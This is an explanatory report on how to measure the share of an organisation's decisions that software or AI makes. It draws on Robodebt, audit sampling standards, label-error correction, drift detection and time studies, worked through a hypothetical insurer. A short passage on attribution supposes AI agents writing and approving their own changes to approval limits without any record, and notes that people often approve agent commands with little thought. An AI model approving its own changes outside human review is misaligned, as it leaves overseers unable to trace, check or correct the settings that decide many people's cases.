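A reviewer who reads every file still sees only the cases the software passes on. Suppose the hypothetical insurer's software pays ordinary claims of up to $1,000 automatically and sends larger ones to staff. On January 1, a manager raises the limit to $1,500. Over the next year, the software settles 60,000 claims that would otherwise have gone to staff, and the share of the insurer's million decisions labeled "system" rises from 74% to 80%. The claims log includes those 60,000 automated decisions but not the manager's decision, which is recorded in another system as a single change ticket, the form IT staff use to request and approve a change.

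The manager made a configuration decision, which is a choice of threshold, rule, prompt, permission or model version that settles many later cases. That decision may well have affected more claims than any other made at the insurer that year, but an analyst who reads only the claims log will miss it.

### From caseworkers to system designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers shifted decision-making power within government agencies. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet the public and judge each case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, a computer does much of the assessment and officials do the rest. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles routine cases without human involvement, and staff design and maintain the software.

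Dutch student grants went through all three stages. Officials once had so much freedom that a department head could decide that a student who arrived by car didn't need a grant. By the early 1980s, officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. From 1986, staff only typed in the forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected to the computer's decision. Bovens and Zouridis argue that the officials' discretion passed to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who had to turn vague legal terms into exact conditions. In one case, they built a particular reading of the travel expense rules into the student finance software, so it affected more than one official's cases, and a court later rejected that reading.

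Automation can also reduce the number of decisions. Before 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a court judged the cases that remained. Under the new system, a camera records the car and a computer issues a fixed fine. A case that could once have involved three human decisions now usually involves just one, made by a computer. The automated share rises partly because the total includes fewer human decisions.

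Bovens and Zouridis base their argument on two Dutch agencies that apply detailed rules to very large numbers of cases. They leave open whether it also holds for work such as teaching, nursing and policing. Their paper is good evidence that discretion can move to designers, but it doesn't measure how much discretion has moved.

### Robodebt's averaging rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much a single rule can determine. Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's data gave employers' totals for longer periods. The scheme divided each total evenly across the fortnights of the job and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a casual worker stayed with one employer all year but worked in only 13 of the 26 fortnights, earning A$2,000 in each, and claimed benefits in the other 13, correctly reporting no income. Averaging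 gives A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the worker appears to have failed to report A$13,000 while on benefits.

Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, an investigation by Australia's acting ombudsman, records how the department's use of averaging changed:

| Period | Who or what calculated the debt | When it used averaging | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | A compliance officer | Only after trying every other way to find the actual income | About 20,000 a year |
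| Interim process, from July 2015 | A compliance officer | Whenever the person didn't reply or gave incomplete information | 100,000 |
| Online system, fully launched in September 2016 | Software, with some cases going to staff | As in the interim process | About 783,000 planned for 2016–17 |

In July 2015, while people were still doing the calculations, the department made averaging the default rather than a last resort. An analyst with only a case log would have seen human decisions until 2016 and dated the important change to the arrival of the software. The software also mattered, however. Glenn notes that during the interim process, everyone who responded spoke to an officer who could listen to their explanation. In the online phase, there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts", according to the royal commission's report, as quoted in AIhub's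 *the flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023).

People made the averaging rule. The department proposed the new approach to a minister in February 2015, and the government approved it. The rule was not AI, because the calculation is just a division and a comparison. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* agrees that the scheme "was not technically an AI system". In the online phase, close to 100% of debts for people who never replied were automated, but the AI share was zero.

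In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) approved a settlement for the people affected and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people on the basis of averaging. The period probably includes the year in which staff did the averaging by hand, so the 433,000 isn't a count of automated decisions. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action had debts that didn't depend on averaging, mostly because the department had used their payslips and bank statements.

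By May 2017, a tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 individual cases. Each ruling was a human decision, but the department kept using averaging until November 2019. If every decision counted equally, those rulings together would count about 29 times as much as the decision to make averaging the default.

The department also changed which cases the software could settle. From February 2017, it sent people with complicated circumstances, and anyone who disputed part of an assessment, to a compliance officer. It stopped automatically adding a 10% recovery fee to the debts of people who had responded. Sending more cases to compliance officers would have lowered the automated share even if the averaging formula stayed the same.

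Reconstructing how all this happened took a public inquiry. According to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the government produced over 958,000 documents and the commission heard 115 witnesses. The commission also uncovered information that the 2021 settlement didn't take into account, which led to a further A$548.5 million settlement that a court approved in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

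### Kinds of configuration decision

Most organizations keep some record of changes to their software, but rarely all in one place. Here are the main kinds of configuration decision, with invented examples from the insurer:

| Kind | Example | Where to look for a record |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Pay ordinary claims up to $1,500 automatically | Change tickets and the claims database |
| Routing rule | Send every storm claim to a specialist team | The workflow software's version history |
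| Prompt | Tell the refund agent to offer a voucher first | The code repository |
| Tool permission | Let an agent issue payments | Access-control records |
| Training data | Leave out claims from before 2023 | The model registry |
| Model version | Replace version 4.1 with 4.2 | The model registry |
| Vendor default | Accept a supplier's new fraud cutoff | Release notes and agent traces |
| Self-adjusting parameter | Let software move the fraud cutoff to keep 500 cases in the investigators' queue | Often only the software's own stored values |

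A model registry is a catalog of a company's models, ideally with the data behind each version and the name of whoever approved it.

The effect of changing a threshold is easy to work out in advance by counting how many of last year's claims fall between the old and new values, such as $1,000 and $1,500. A new sentence in a prompt might change five decisions or 50,000, and the only way to find out is to run the old and new prompts on the same cases. Self-adjusting parameters are the hardest to trace, because the software may change them every night without anyone opening a ticket.

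### Recovering the history of the settings

An analyst can reconstruct the insurer's configuration decisions in five steps:

1. **Collect the records.** These include change tickets, code commits (saved changes to a program's source code), model registries and database change records. The database records matter because an employee with the right access can edit a limit directly, without a ticket or a commit.
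2. **Build a timeline for each setting.** It should give every value the setting has had and when each took effect. The date of a commit isn't enough, because a programmer might save a change on Monday that doesn't reach the live system until Thursday.
3. **Stamp each case with the versions in force.** The relevant moment is the decision, so a claim that arrived on December 30 and was still waiting on January 2 belongs under the new limit.
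4. **Find out who proposed, wrote, tested and approved each change.** These may be four different people, or an AI agent may have done some of the work.
5. **Look for changes in the case data that no record explains.** The methods for this come from research on concept drift.

For the higher approval limit, the result might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setting | Automatic approval limit for ordinary claims |
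| Old and new values | $1,000 and $1,500 |
| In force from | January 1 |
| Proposed by | Claims operations manager |
| Written by | A coding agent using a programmer's login |
| Tested by | Data team, on 5,000 past claims |
| Approved by | Head of claims |
| Decisions affected in the first year | 60,000 |

A code repository, like a claims log, might record the coding agent's work under the programmer's name. Approving a ticket can also be a formality, just as approving a claim can, so an analyst should check whether the head of claims saw the test results and could have refused the change.

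When a company introduces a change gradually, dates alone can't identify which version made a decision. If a new model handles 10% of claims for a month while the old one handles the rest, only the software can record which model handled each claim, so it should write the version into the case log with each decision.

Some recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would make this work easier. The commission wanted agencies to make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available for independent expert scrutiny. It also asked the benefits agency to document the assumptions behind its debt-recovery proposals and to define clearly which groups a process excludes. Publishing the current rules would let outsiders see what the software does, but an analyst studying a trend would also need the old rules.

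### What the higher limit changed

Once the cases have version stamps, the analyst can replay this year's claims under last year's limit. If the old limit would have sent 60,000 more claims to staff, lowering the automated share to 74%, the new limit accounts for the whole six-point rise. If the replay gives 76%, two of the six points came from something else, such as a larger number of small claims.

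To replay a fixed limit, the insurer needs only the claim amounts. To replay a learned model, it must have kept the old model and the data that model would have had at the time of each decision. It can't replay staff judgment, but past decisions give a rough guide to what staff would have decided. Suppose staff used to refuse 5% of claims between $1,000 and $1,500, and the software now pays all of them. The new limit then changed the outcome of about 3,000 of the 60,000 claims in that range.

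The automated share may also have risen by less than the labels indicate. If staff had been approving half of the 60,000 claims without opening the files, those 30,000 decisions were already effectively automated, and the corrected share rose by three points instead of six.

### Finding changes that nobody recorded

Concept drift is a change over time in the patterns that data follow. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) applies the term to a process that changes while someone is analyzing it, so one log covers several versions of the process. Methods for detecting drift compare recent cases with older ones to find a date when behavior changed more than chance would explain.

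A simple version compares two windows of cases. Let p₁ be the automated share in the earlier window, p₂ the share in the later one, p the share in both together, and n the number of cases in each. Then

z = (p₂ − p₁) ÷ √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The insurer's share is 74% in the last 1,000 claims before the new limit and 80% in the first 1,000 after it. With p = 0.77, z is about 3.2, so chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 700 comparisons. The software then moves both windows forward and repeats the test through the rest of the log.

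Repeating the test creates false alarms. The insurer settles a million claims a year, so testing after every 1,000 claims means about 1,000 tests a year. At the usual 5% significance level, about 50 of them would indicate a change even if nothing had changed. The analyst can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence or using larger windows, though larger windows take longer to detect a real change.

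Splitting the claims by size makes the test much more sensitive. The automated share of ordinary claims between $1,000 and $1,500 jumped from zero to 100% on January 1, and a dozen claims would be enough to reveal that change. A chi-squared test can detect changes the analyst hasn't thought of by comparing the number of cases on every path through the process before and after each date.

The choice of what to compare matters because, according to the survey, drift can affect the order of activities, the data, the timing or other aspects of a process. The insurer's new limit changed only the amount separating claims paid automatically from those sent to staff. Both paths already existed, so a method that checks only which paths exist would miss the change.

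Comparing adjacent time windows can also miss gradual changes, which *Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces* (2020) distinguishes from sudden ones. If a self-adjusting fraud cutoff moves by 0.001 a night, each week looks almost the same as the week before, so the analyst should also compare each month with a fixed period, such as the previous January.

A storm could lower the automated share by bringing in thousands of large claims, even if no one changed a setting. To account for this, the analyst should compare similar claims, then match the dates of any remaining changes to the timeline of settings and ask staff about dates with no match. Some workflow software also logs changes to a process, and these logs could explain some of the unmatched dates. According to *CONDA-PM* (2020), a review of drift analysis, they can cover both changes to the whole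 process and exceptions for a single case.

### Silent updates by a vendor

An insurer that uses a vendor's language model may not know when the model changes. Vendors often offer a general model name that always points to their latest version. The insurer's software keeps requesting the same name, so the insurer's code and tickets show no change.

Agent traces can reveal the switch. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that responded. In the specification's own examples, the requested model is "gpt-4" and the responding one is "gpt-4-0613". An invented trace from the insurer might include:

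| Date | Requested model | Responding model |
|---|---|---|
| June 3 | claims-llm | claims-llm-2026-02 |
| June 4 | claims-llm | claims-llm-2026-05 |

The insurer can then label every case from June 4 onward with the new version. It doesn't need complete traces for this, because even a small daily sample would show when the name changed.

This check depends on the company's record-keeping and the vendor's honesty. The field that records which model responded is recommended but not required, and a vendor could alter a model without changing its name. As a second check, the insurer could send the same 500 old claims to the model every week and compare the answers. Language models can answer the same question differently on different days, so the insurer would first have to measure how much the answers normally vary.

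Changing a prompt can affect a model's decisions as much as updating the model can, but the conventions make recording system instructions optional and recommend against recording tool definitions by default. A company worried about sensitive text could store a hash of each prompt, a short code computed from the text that changes whenever the text does. The trace would then show when the prompt changed, while the company kept the prompts themselves somewhere safer.

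### Who decided the later cases?

On one view, the people who set a rule have already decided every case it later settles. If the head of claims approves automatic payment of ordinary claims up to $1,500, a $1,200 payment in August carries out that decision. Bovens and Zouridis support something like this view when they call system designers the new equivalents of the officials who used to judge cases. The Australian law that treats a program's decision as the Secretary's own also fits this view.

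Robodebt is a strong example for this view because the rule's effects were so predictable. Murphy wrote that it should have been obvious to the senior officials and ministers responsible that many people on benefits don't have a stable income. Anyone who understood the formula could have worked out what it would do to a casual worker with no payslips. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers and officials knew the scheme was unlawful, but they could have decided how the department would calculate debts even if they were mistaken about the law.

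The opposing view is that people have less influence over later cases when they are less able to foresee the results. Someone who approves a new model may know that it is 2% more accurate on old claims but not which customers it will refuse. An analyst could test how well people foresee results by asking those who approved a change to predict its outcome in a sample of later cases. For the $1,500 limit, they should get nearly every case right. For a model that pays 90% of claims, someone who always guessed "pay" would be right 90% of the time, so the sample should contain equal numbers of payments and refusals. If approvers then scored close to 50%, they could not foresee the model's individual decisions and, on this view, did not make them.

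Staff also have less influence over decisions when a supplier or the software chooses a setting. If a supplier changes a fraud cutoff and the insurer accepts updates automatically, the insurer's staff chose the supplier and the update policy, but the supplier chose the cutoff. If the cutoff adjusts itself to produce the queue of 500 cases a manager asked for, the manager decided how many claims would await investigation, and the software decided which ones.

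AI agents make attribution even harder when they write the changes. The best evidence so far comes from AI development and programming. In the *Atria Dawn* project, AI proposed most of the chosen methods and parameters, but people made most of the final choices. People may give such approvals little thought, since most testers of Claude Code approved a clearly dangerous command. This evidence covers technical work in general, and most code edits don't change who gets a loan or a benefit. There appear to be no published counts of how often agents change approval limits, routing rules or prompts at insurers or public agencies.

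Shu and Wei put the opposing view into a formula. They let T be the chance of tracing an important action back to a human decision-maker, and E the amount of AI decision-making in an organization, weighted by impact and reach. They then argue that

T ≤ β ÷ (1 + γE)

where β and γ are positive constants. Traceability falls toward zero as AI makes more decisions. But this result follows from an assumption that traceability is inversely proportional to the number of paths by which a decision could have come about, and they offer no data to support it. An insurer could trace all 60,000 of its extra automatic payments to one approved ticket. It would lose the trail if an agent proposed the new limit, a second agent approved it and nobody kept a record, even if the limit affected only 100 claims.

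The first view is reasonable for assigning responsibility, but it doesn't work for counting. If setting a rule counted as human input into every later case, the automated share would be zero wherever a person had configured the software, including in Robodebt's online phase. Ignoring configuration decisions would be just as misleading, because the insurer's records would then show 60,000 decisions moving to software for no apparent reason.

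Keeping two lists is better. The case list labels each decision by who or what acted on that case and records which versions of the settings were in force. The configuration list has one entry per change and separately records the type of actor that proposed, wrote, tested and approved it. An analyst can then calculate an automated share for each list and decide later how to weight the two shares. If agents began approving their own changes to the insurer's settings, the automated share of configuration decisions would rise, even if software still settled 80% of claims.

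## Estimating the share from a sample of cases

A share calculated from the case list is only as accurate as the list's labels, and a person usually has to check those. To learn whether Meyer examined claim 1042, someone has to read the file, see which documents Meyer opened and perhaps ask Meyer. At 15 minutes a case, checking the hypothetical insurer's million decisions would take 250,000 hours, or about a year's work for 140 people. Checking 800 would take 200 hours, and a well-chosen sample of that size can estimate the automated share to within about 1.5 percentage points.

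### Methods from financial auditing

Financial auditors can't examine every invoice, so they check a sample and estimate how much error the rest contain. Their standards need few changes to apply to samples of decisions. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish version of an international standard, requires auditors to give every item a chance of selection. In statistical sampling, they must also know that chance, which lets them calculate how far the sample's result is likely to be from the true figure.

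The simplest method is to number the cases and select the sample with a random number generator. An auditor can also take every 2,000th case from a random starting point, provided the log has no repeating pattern that matches the interval. If the auditor picks whichever files are convenient, the statistical calculations no longer apply, even if the auditor tries to avoid bias. Taking a block of neighboring cases, such as all claims from one week in March, rarely works either, because neighboring cases tend to be alike and a storm might have filled that week with unusual claims.

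The size of the log has almost no effect on the precision of the estimate. A sample of 400 is about as precise for 800,000 decisions as for 80,000, so a company with ten times as many decisions doesn't need a larger sample. However, a company needs a separate sample for each department or product whose share it wants to know.

Auditors often divide items into groups of similar items, called strata, and sample each group separately. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, notes that this can reduce the number of items they have to check. The log's labels make good strata even though some are wrong, because most cases labeled "system" really are automated.

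Some of the sampled files will be missing. Replacing them with other files could bias the result, because the missing files may be the ones nobody looked after or examined. When auditors test a company's controls, the PCAOB tells them to treat cases they can't check as failures in most circumstances. That is the cautious choice when testing whether a control works, but an estimate of the automated share can be too high or too low. The analyst should therefore calculate the share twice, counting the missing cases once as automated and once as human, as with decisions by unknown actors.

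### Checking 800 of the insurer's decisions

The earlier examples simply assumed how many of the insurer's 800,000 "system" labels and 200,000 user IDs were misleading. Suppose an auditor now treats each user ID as a "human" label, draws 400 cases at random from each group and looks for substantive human input, using review times, records of opened documents and interviews:

| Label in the log | Decisions | Files checked | Found to be automated | Estimated automated decisions |
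|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 800,000 | 400 | 392 (98%) | 784,000 |
| Human | 200,000 | 400 | 120 (30%) | 60,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 800 | | 844,000 |

People had substantive input into 2% of the "system" cases, perhaps because staff made the decisions and a nightly job posted them. In 30% of the "human" cases, nobody had any. Weighting each result by its group's share of all decisions gives

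automated share = 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 84.4%

The auditor found 512 automated cases among the 800 files, or 64%, but the files must be weighted because half of them came from the "human" group, which makes up only a fifth of the decisions. Each "system" file represents 2,000 decisions and each "human" file represents 500.

Another random sample would give a slightly different answer. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. If W is a group's share of all decisions, r the automated rate found in it and n the number of files checked, then

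standard error = √( Σ W² × r(1 − r) ÷ n )

= √( 0.8² × 0.98 × 0.02 ÷ 400 + 0.2² × 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 400 ) ≈ 0.7 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 83.0% to 85.8%. The log's uncorrected 80% is well below it.

If the auditor had ignored the labels and drawn 800 cases from the whole log, the standard error would have been about 1.3 points. Matching the stratified sample's precision would have taken roughly 2,500 cases. The equal split also helped because it included more "human" cases, whose labels are often wrong, than a proportional split would have. The ideal split for these error rates, about 440 "system" cases and 360 "human" ones, would hardly have improved the precision.

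The interval accounts only for chance differences between samples. The PCAOB warns that an auditor could examine every item and still reach the wrong conclusion by failing to recognize an error. If the insurer's auditor mistakenly saw substantive input in another 2% of the "system" cases, the estimate would fall by 1.6 points, more than the margin of error. Two people should therefore judge some of the same files independently. If they often disagree, the definition of substantive input needs revision before anyone checks more files.

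The auditor can estimate the AI share from the same 800 files by also noting whether a learned model set each outcome. Suppose a model did so in 98 of the 392 automated "system" cases and 60 of the 120 automated "human" ones. The AI share is then 0.8 × 98/400 + 0.2 × 60/400 = 22.6%, with a margin of about 3.4 points. The margin is wider because the "system" label doesn't separate models from fixed rules. If the insurer has a list of which software versions contain a model, the auditor can use it to form better groups.

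### Selecting in proportion to money

An auditor can estimate the share of money that software decides by sampling dollars instead of cases, which IAASA calls monetary unit sampling. The auditor lists the claims with a running total of their amounts, picks dollars at regular intervals from a random start, and examines the claim that contains each chosen dollar.

Suppose customers claim $800 million in a year and the auditor picks every millionth dollar. A $30,000 claim has a 3% chance of selection, a $300 claim has a 0.03% chance, and any claim of $1 million or more is certain to be selected. If 200 of the 800 chosen dollars belong to claims that software decided alone, the automated share by money is about 25%, plus or minus three percentage points. The auditor doesn't need to weight the results by claim size, because larger claims were already more likely to be selected.

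The running total has to use the amount claimed. If it used the amount paid, fully refused claims would count as zero dollars and could never enter the sample, which would leave out some of the decisions that matter most to customers.

### Correcting the labels with error rates

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978. For the insurer's log, let q be the share of decisions labeled "system" and p the true automated share. Sensitivity, Se, is the share of automated decisions that the log labels "system". Specificity, Sp, is the share of decisions with substantive human input that the log labels "human".

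As Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain, the formula comes from writing down where the positive labels come from. Some belong to automated decisions with correct labels and the rest to human decisions with wrong ones:

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

The audit found an estimated 844,000 automated decisions, 784,000 of which had the "system" label, so Se is 0.929. Of the 156,000 decisions with substantive human input, 140,000 had the "human" label, so Sp is 0.897. The log's own figure for q is 0.8. Then

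p = (0.8 + 0.897 − 1) ÷ (0.929 + 0.897 − 1) = 84.4%

The two methods had to agree because both error rates came from the same 800 files. An insurer that has audited its own log gains nothing from the correction formula, which is meant for an analyst who has only a log and wants to use error rates from an audit of something else.

Even with good error rates, the corrected estimate can be very uncertain. Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because the study that measured it included only 32 people without HIV. An audit of a highly automated company could have a similar weakness if it found only a few dozen decisions with real human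 input.

### When error rates don't transfer

Suppose a second insurer labels 50% of its decisions "system". Correcting that figure with the first insurer's error rates gives an automated share of 48%. But suppose the second insurer's staff handle far more cases than the first's and give no substantive input on 60% of the decisions labeled "human". If 2% of its "system" labels are wrong, as at the first insurer, its true automated share is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 79%. The corrected estimate is then slightly further from the true share than the uncorrected 50%.

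Se and Sp are specific to a log and the people who produced it, because they depend on whether agents have their own accounts, how nightly jobs post decisions, and how carefully staff review. Two insurers that buy the same claims software could still differ on all three. The rates can also change from year to year within one company.

Borrowing the 98% and 30% from the first audit instead wouldn't solve this. In that audit, 98% of "system" labels were right and 30% of "human" labels were wrong. Epidemiologists call the shares of correct labels, here 98% and 70%, predictive values. The formulas in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* show that predictive values depend on the true share as well as on Se and Sp, so they would differ at a company with a different automated share even if its logging had the same Se and Sp.

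Sometimes an impossible result shows that borrowed error rates are wrong. With the first insurer's rates, a company that labels only 5% of its decisions "system" would have a corrected share of about −6%. Edwards and colleagues point out that a result below 0% or above 100% means the error rates and the observed share are incompatible. But borrowed rates can also be wrong when the result is plausible, as with the second insurer's 48%.

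Comparisons are even easier to get wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied AI models that grade other models' answers. On biology questions, one grader's value of Se + Sp − 1 was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using the same error rates for both models on these questions could make the more accurate model look worse, with apparently high confidence. An analyst comparing two departments, or the same department in two years, should therefore audit some cases from each.

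A mistake in an error rate changes the estimated share more when Se + Sp − 1 is smaller, because the correction divides by that quantity. At the insurer it is about 0.83. If it were 0.2, the same mistake in a borrowed rate would change the estimate about four times as much.

Researchers often have to assume that error rates measured on one set of cases hold for another, because checking is expensive. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI model to judge whether items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. It then used error rates from 164 pairs checked by people to correct the results for 65,704 pairs. The larger set included pairs that compared two human reviewers, but the checked set did not. The paper calls the transfer "plausible but untested", and a company that borrows error rates should disclose that its own assumption is also untested.

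### Observing staff at random moments

An auditor reading files sees only the decisions recorded in them. In work sampling, an observer instead notes what staff are doing at randomly chosen moments. The share of observations that show an activity estimates the share of time staff spend on it. The British statistician L. H. C. Tippett developed the method for textile mills and described it in 1935 as taking "snap readings" of machines and workers.

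If p is the expected proportion, e the margin of error and z the number of standard errors in the interval (1.96 for 95% confidence), the number of observations needed is

n = z² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

If an activity takes up about 30% of working time, estimating its share to within three percentage points at 95% confidence requires 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.03², or about 897 observations. If there is no prior estimate of the share, it is safest to assume 50%, which requires the largest sample, 1,068 observations.

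US schools use this method on a large scale. Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, pays for some of the health services that schools provide. A school nurse or therapist may do Medicaid work and other work on the same day. CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, says in *What is a Random Moment Time Study?* (2024) that states can use random moments to estimate how staff divide their time, and then apply the result to salaries and benefits.

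CMS's *Delivering Services in School-Based Settings* (2023) requires that every moment of the paid working day have an equal chance of selection and that the study follow each employee's actual schedule. With p = 0.5 and a margin of error of five points, the sample-size formula gives 385 moments. CMS recommends drawing 15% more, for a total of 443, because some people won't respond. The answer codes must cover everything staff do while paid, including lunch and sick leave.

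CMS also lets a state discard missing answers if more than 85% of the responses are valid. If the rate is lower, every missing answer counts as non-Medicaid time. Suppose 380 of 443 people respond and 152 of them were doing Medicaid work. The state can discard the missing answers, which gives 40%. With ten fewer responses and the same proportion of Medicaid work, the result is 148 out of 443, or 33%. The rule gives states a strong reason to collect responses, but the 33% is a penalty rather than a best estimate. A company measuring its own decisions should calculate the range of results that the missing answers allow.

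Advance notice is another difficulty. The guide encourages states to give no notice, but CMS (2024) generally accepts up to two days' notice and two days to respond. That may be harmless for a therapist with a fixed timetable, but a manager who knew that a study would ask about Thursday at 2:15 could easily arrange to be reading a claim file then. A manager who answered on Saturday might also not remember what they had been doing.

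Federal audits of these studies have found expensive mistakes. HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, reviewed ten state agencies and identified $435.4 million in school claims that didn't follow federal requirements. In Texas, it found wrong codes on 274 of 3,161 moments that a contractor had classed as covered medical services, and the state had left some eligible moments out of the study. HHS OIG's *New Jersey Improperly Claimed Tens of Millions for Medicaid School-Based Administrative Costs* found the state's coding mostly incorrect or unsupported. The HIPAA Journal's *HHS-OIG* reports that a later audit rejected $551.4 million of the roughly $590 million that Pennsylvania had claimed.

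These problems arose because states and contractors left moments out, chose the wrong codes or failed to keep evidence, not because of the sample-size formula. Some of these errors brought in more federal money. A company that wants to show investors a high automated share, or a regulator a low one, would be similarly tempted, so the people who code the answers should have no stake in the result.

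### Shares of time and shares of decisions

Even a perfect time study doesn't give the share of decisions that are automated. Software may settle a claim in a fraction of a second, and an observer watching the staff will never see it. Sampling by time also gives too much weight to slow decisions. Suppose an employee approves 60 claims in an hour and spends the next hour investigating one. Half of the randomly sampled moments will fall on the investigation, on average, although it is only one of 61 decisions.

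Work sampling is still a good check on a file audit. The auditor estimated that people had substantive input into 156,000 of the insurer's decisions. Suppose the insurer has 80 claims staff who each work 1,700 hours a year, and a time study shows that they spend 30% of that time, or 40,800 hours in total, examining cases. If an examination takes 15 minutes on average, they could examine about 163,000 cases, which is close to the audit's estimate. If the study had shown only 5,000 hours, the 156,000 decisions would have averaged less than two minutes of attention each, and the auditor should recheck what counted as substantive input.

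Work sampling can also find decisions that are never logged, such as those made by phone. It will catch few of them if they are quick, but even a few show that the log is incomplete.

### Rare and serious decisions

A random sample of cases will probably miss the decisions people care about most. If the insurer cancels 500 policies for fraud each year, a sample of 800 from a million decisions will more likely than not include none of them. The auditor should put such decisions in a separate group and check a much larger fraction of them. This is easier if a decision-rights register lists them. The PCAOB advises auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of relying on a sample. Reading all 500 cancellation files would take about 125 hours.

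For larger groups the auditor still has to sample, and finding no failures in a sample doesn't mean there are none in the group. Suppose the insurer requires a person to examine every injury claim before refusing it. An auditor checks 300 of 20,000 refusals and finds that a person examined each one. If the true failure rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no failures about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%, so up to about 200 of the 20,000 claims could have been refused without anyone examining them.

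A handy approximation for the upper limit is

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

In an example from the PCAOB, finding no deviations in 60 items can support a conclusion that the deviation rate is no more than 5%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the insurer's auditor would need to find no deviations in about 3,000 cases, which would take 750 hours to read. It may then be cheaper to change the software so that it can't issue a refusal until someone has opened the file.

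### Cases that share a rule or a reviewer

The margins above assume that the auditor chose each file separately. Choosing 20 claims handlers and reading 20 files from each is often more convenient, but one handler's files tend to be alike. If the first ten show no sign of examination, the next ten probably won't either, so they add less information than files from ten other handlers would.

The design effect measures the loss. If m is the number of cases from each handler and ρ is how alike those cases are, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then

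design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 files per handler and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The 400 "human" files therefore give only as much precision as about 138 separately chosen files, and the margin of error on the 30% estimate grows from 4.5 to 7.6 percentage points.

Sampling cases that share a rule can reduce the effective sample size much more. Suppose each of the insurer's routing rules sends its cases either to a screen that shows the full file or to one with little more than an approve button, and the screen determines whether anyone examines the case. An auditor who picked 20 rules and read 20 cases under each would find the same answer in every case under a given rule. The design effect would be 20, so the 400 files would provide no more information than one file from each rule.

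If the auditor has to sample groups, the calculation should keep each group together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* uses one such method, the cluster bootstrap. Its pairs came from 82 papers, and pairs from the same paper are related. A computer drew 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, took all the relevant pairs from each, and recalculated the result. It did this 10,000 times, and the spread of the results gave the margin of error. The insurer's auditor could do the same with handlers or rules in place of papers.

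Choosing cases individually from the whole log avoids the problem when estimating last year's share, but not when predicting next year's. If one rule covers 300,000 of the insurer's million decisions, changing that rule could move the share by up to 30 percentage points, even if last year's interval was narrow.

### Estimating decisions missing from the log

A sample from the log can't include decisions that the log lacks. For the same reason, the PCAOB says that auditors who suspect a company left out some sales should sample shipping documents, not the recorded sales. An analyst might find unlogged decisions in emails, minutes or interviews, but that second source will be incomplete too. The analyst can use the two incomplete lists to estimate how many decisions are missing from both.

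Suppose a claims office settles some disputes by phone. An analyst finds 120 of these settlements in emails, and staff remember 80 in interviews. Matching dates and customers shows that 48 are on both lists. The emails therefore contain 48 of the 80 settlements that staff remembered, or 60%. If the emails also contain 60% of all phone settlements, the total is

120 × 80 ÷ 48 = 200

Together, the two lists contain 152 different settlements, so about 48 are on neither. Biologists use the same calculation to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With lists this short, the 95% margin is about plus or minus 27.

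The estimate depends on the lists being independent, meaning that a settlement in the emails is no more likely than any other to come up in an interview. That is doubtful because large disputes probably produce more emails and are easier to remember, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Splitting the settlements by size and estimating each group separately would help. Settlements that staff want to hide may be missing from both lists, and no calculation can correct for that.

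Missed matches have the opposite effect. If the analyst misses eight of the 48 matches because people misremembered dates, the overlap falls to 40 and the estimate rises to 240.

Adding 200 human decisions would barely change the automated share of the insurer's million decisions, but it could change one office's share considerably. If an office's log has 1,000 decisions, 840 of them automated, but omits 200 phone settlements made by people, adding those settlements lowers its automated share from 84% to 70%.

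### Having AI label every case

A language model could read the files, notes and messages for all million decisions and judge whether each had substantive human input. It would make mistakes, so its total would be unreliable on its own. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to combine such labels with a much smaller set of correct ones. In its simplest form,

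estimate = average of the AI's labels + average of (correct label − AI's label) in the checked cases

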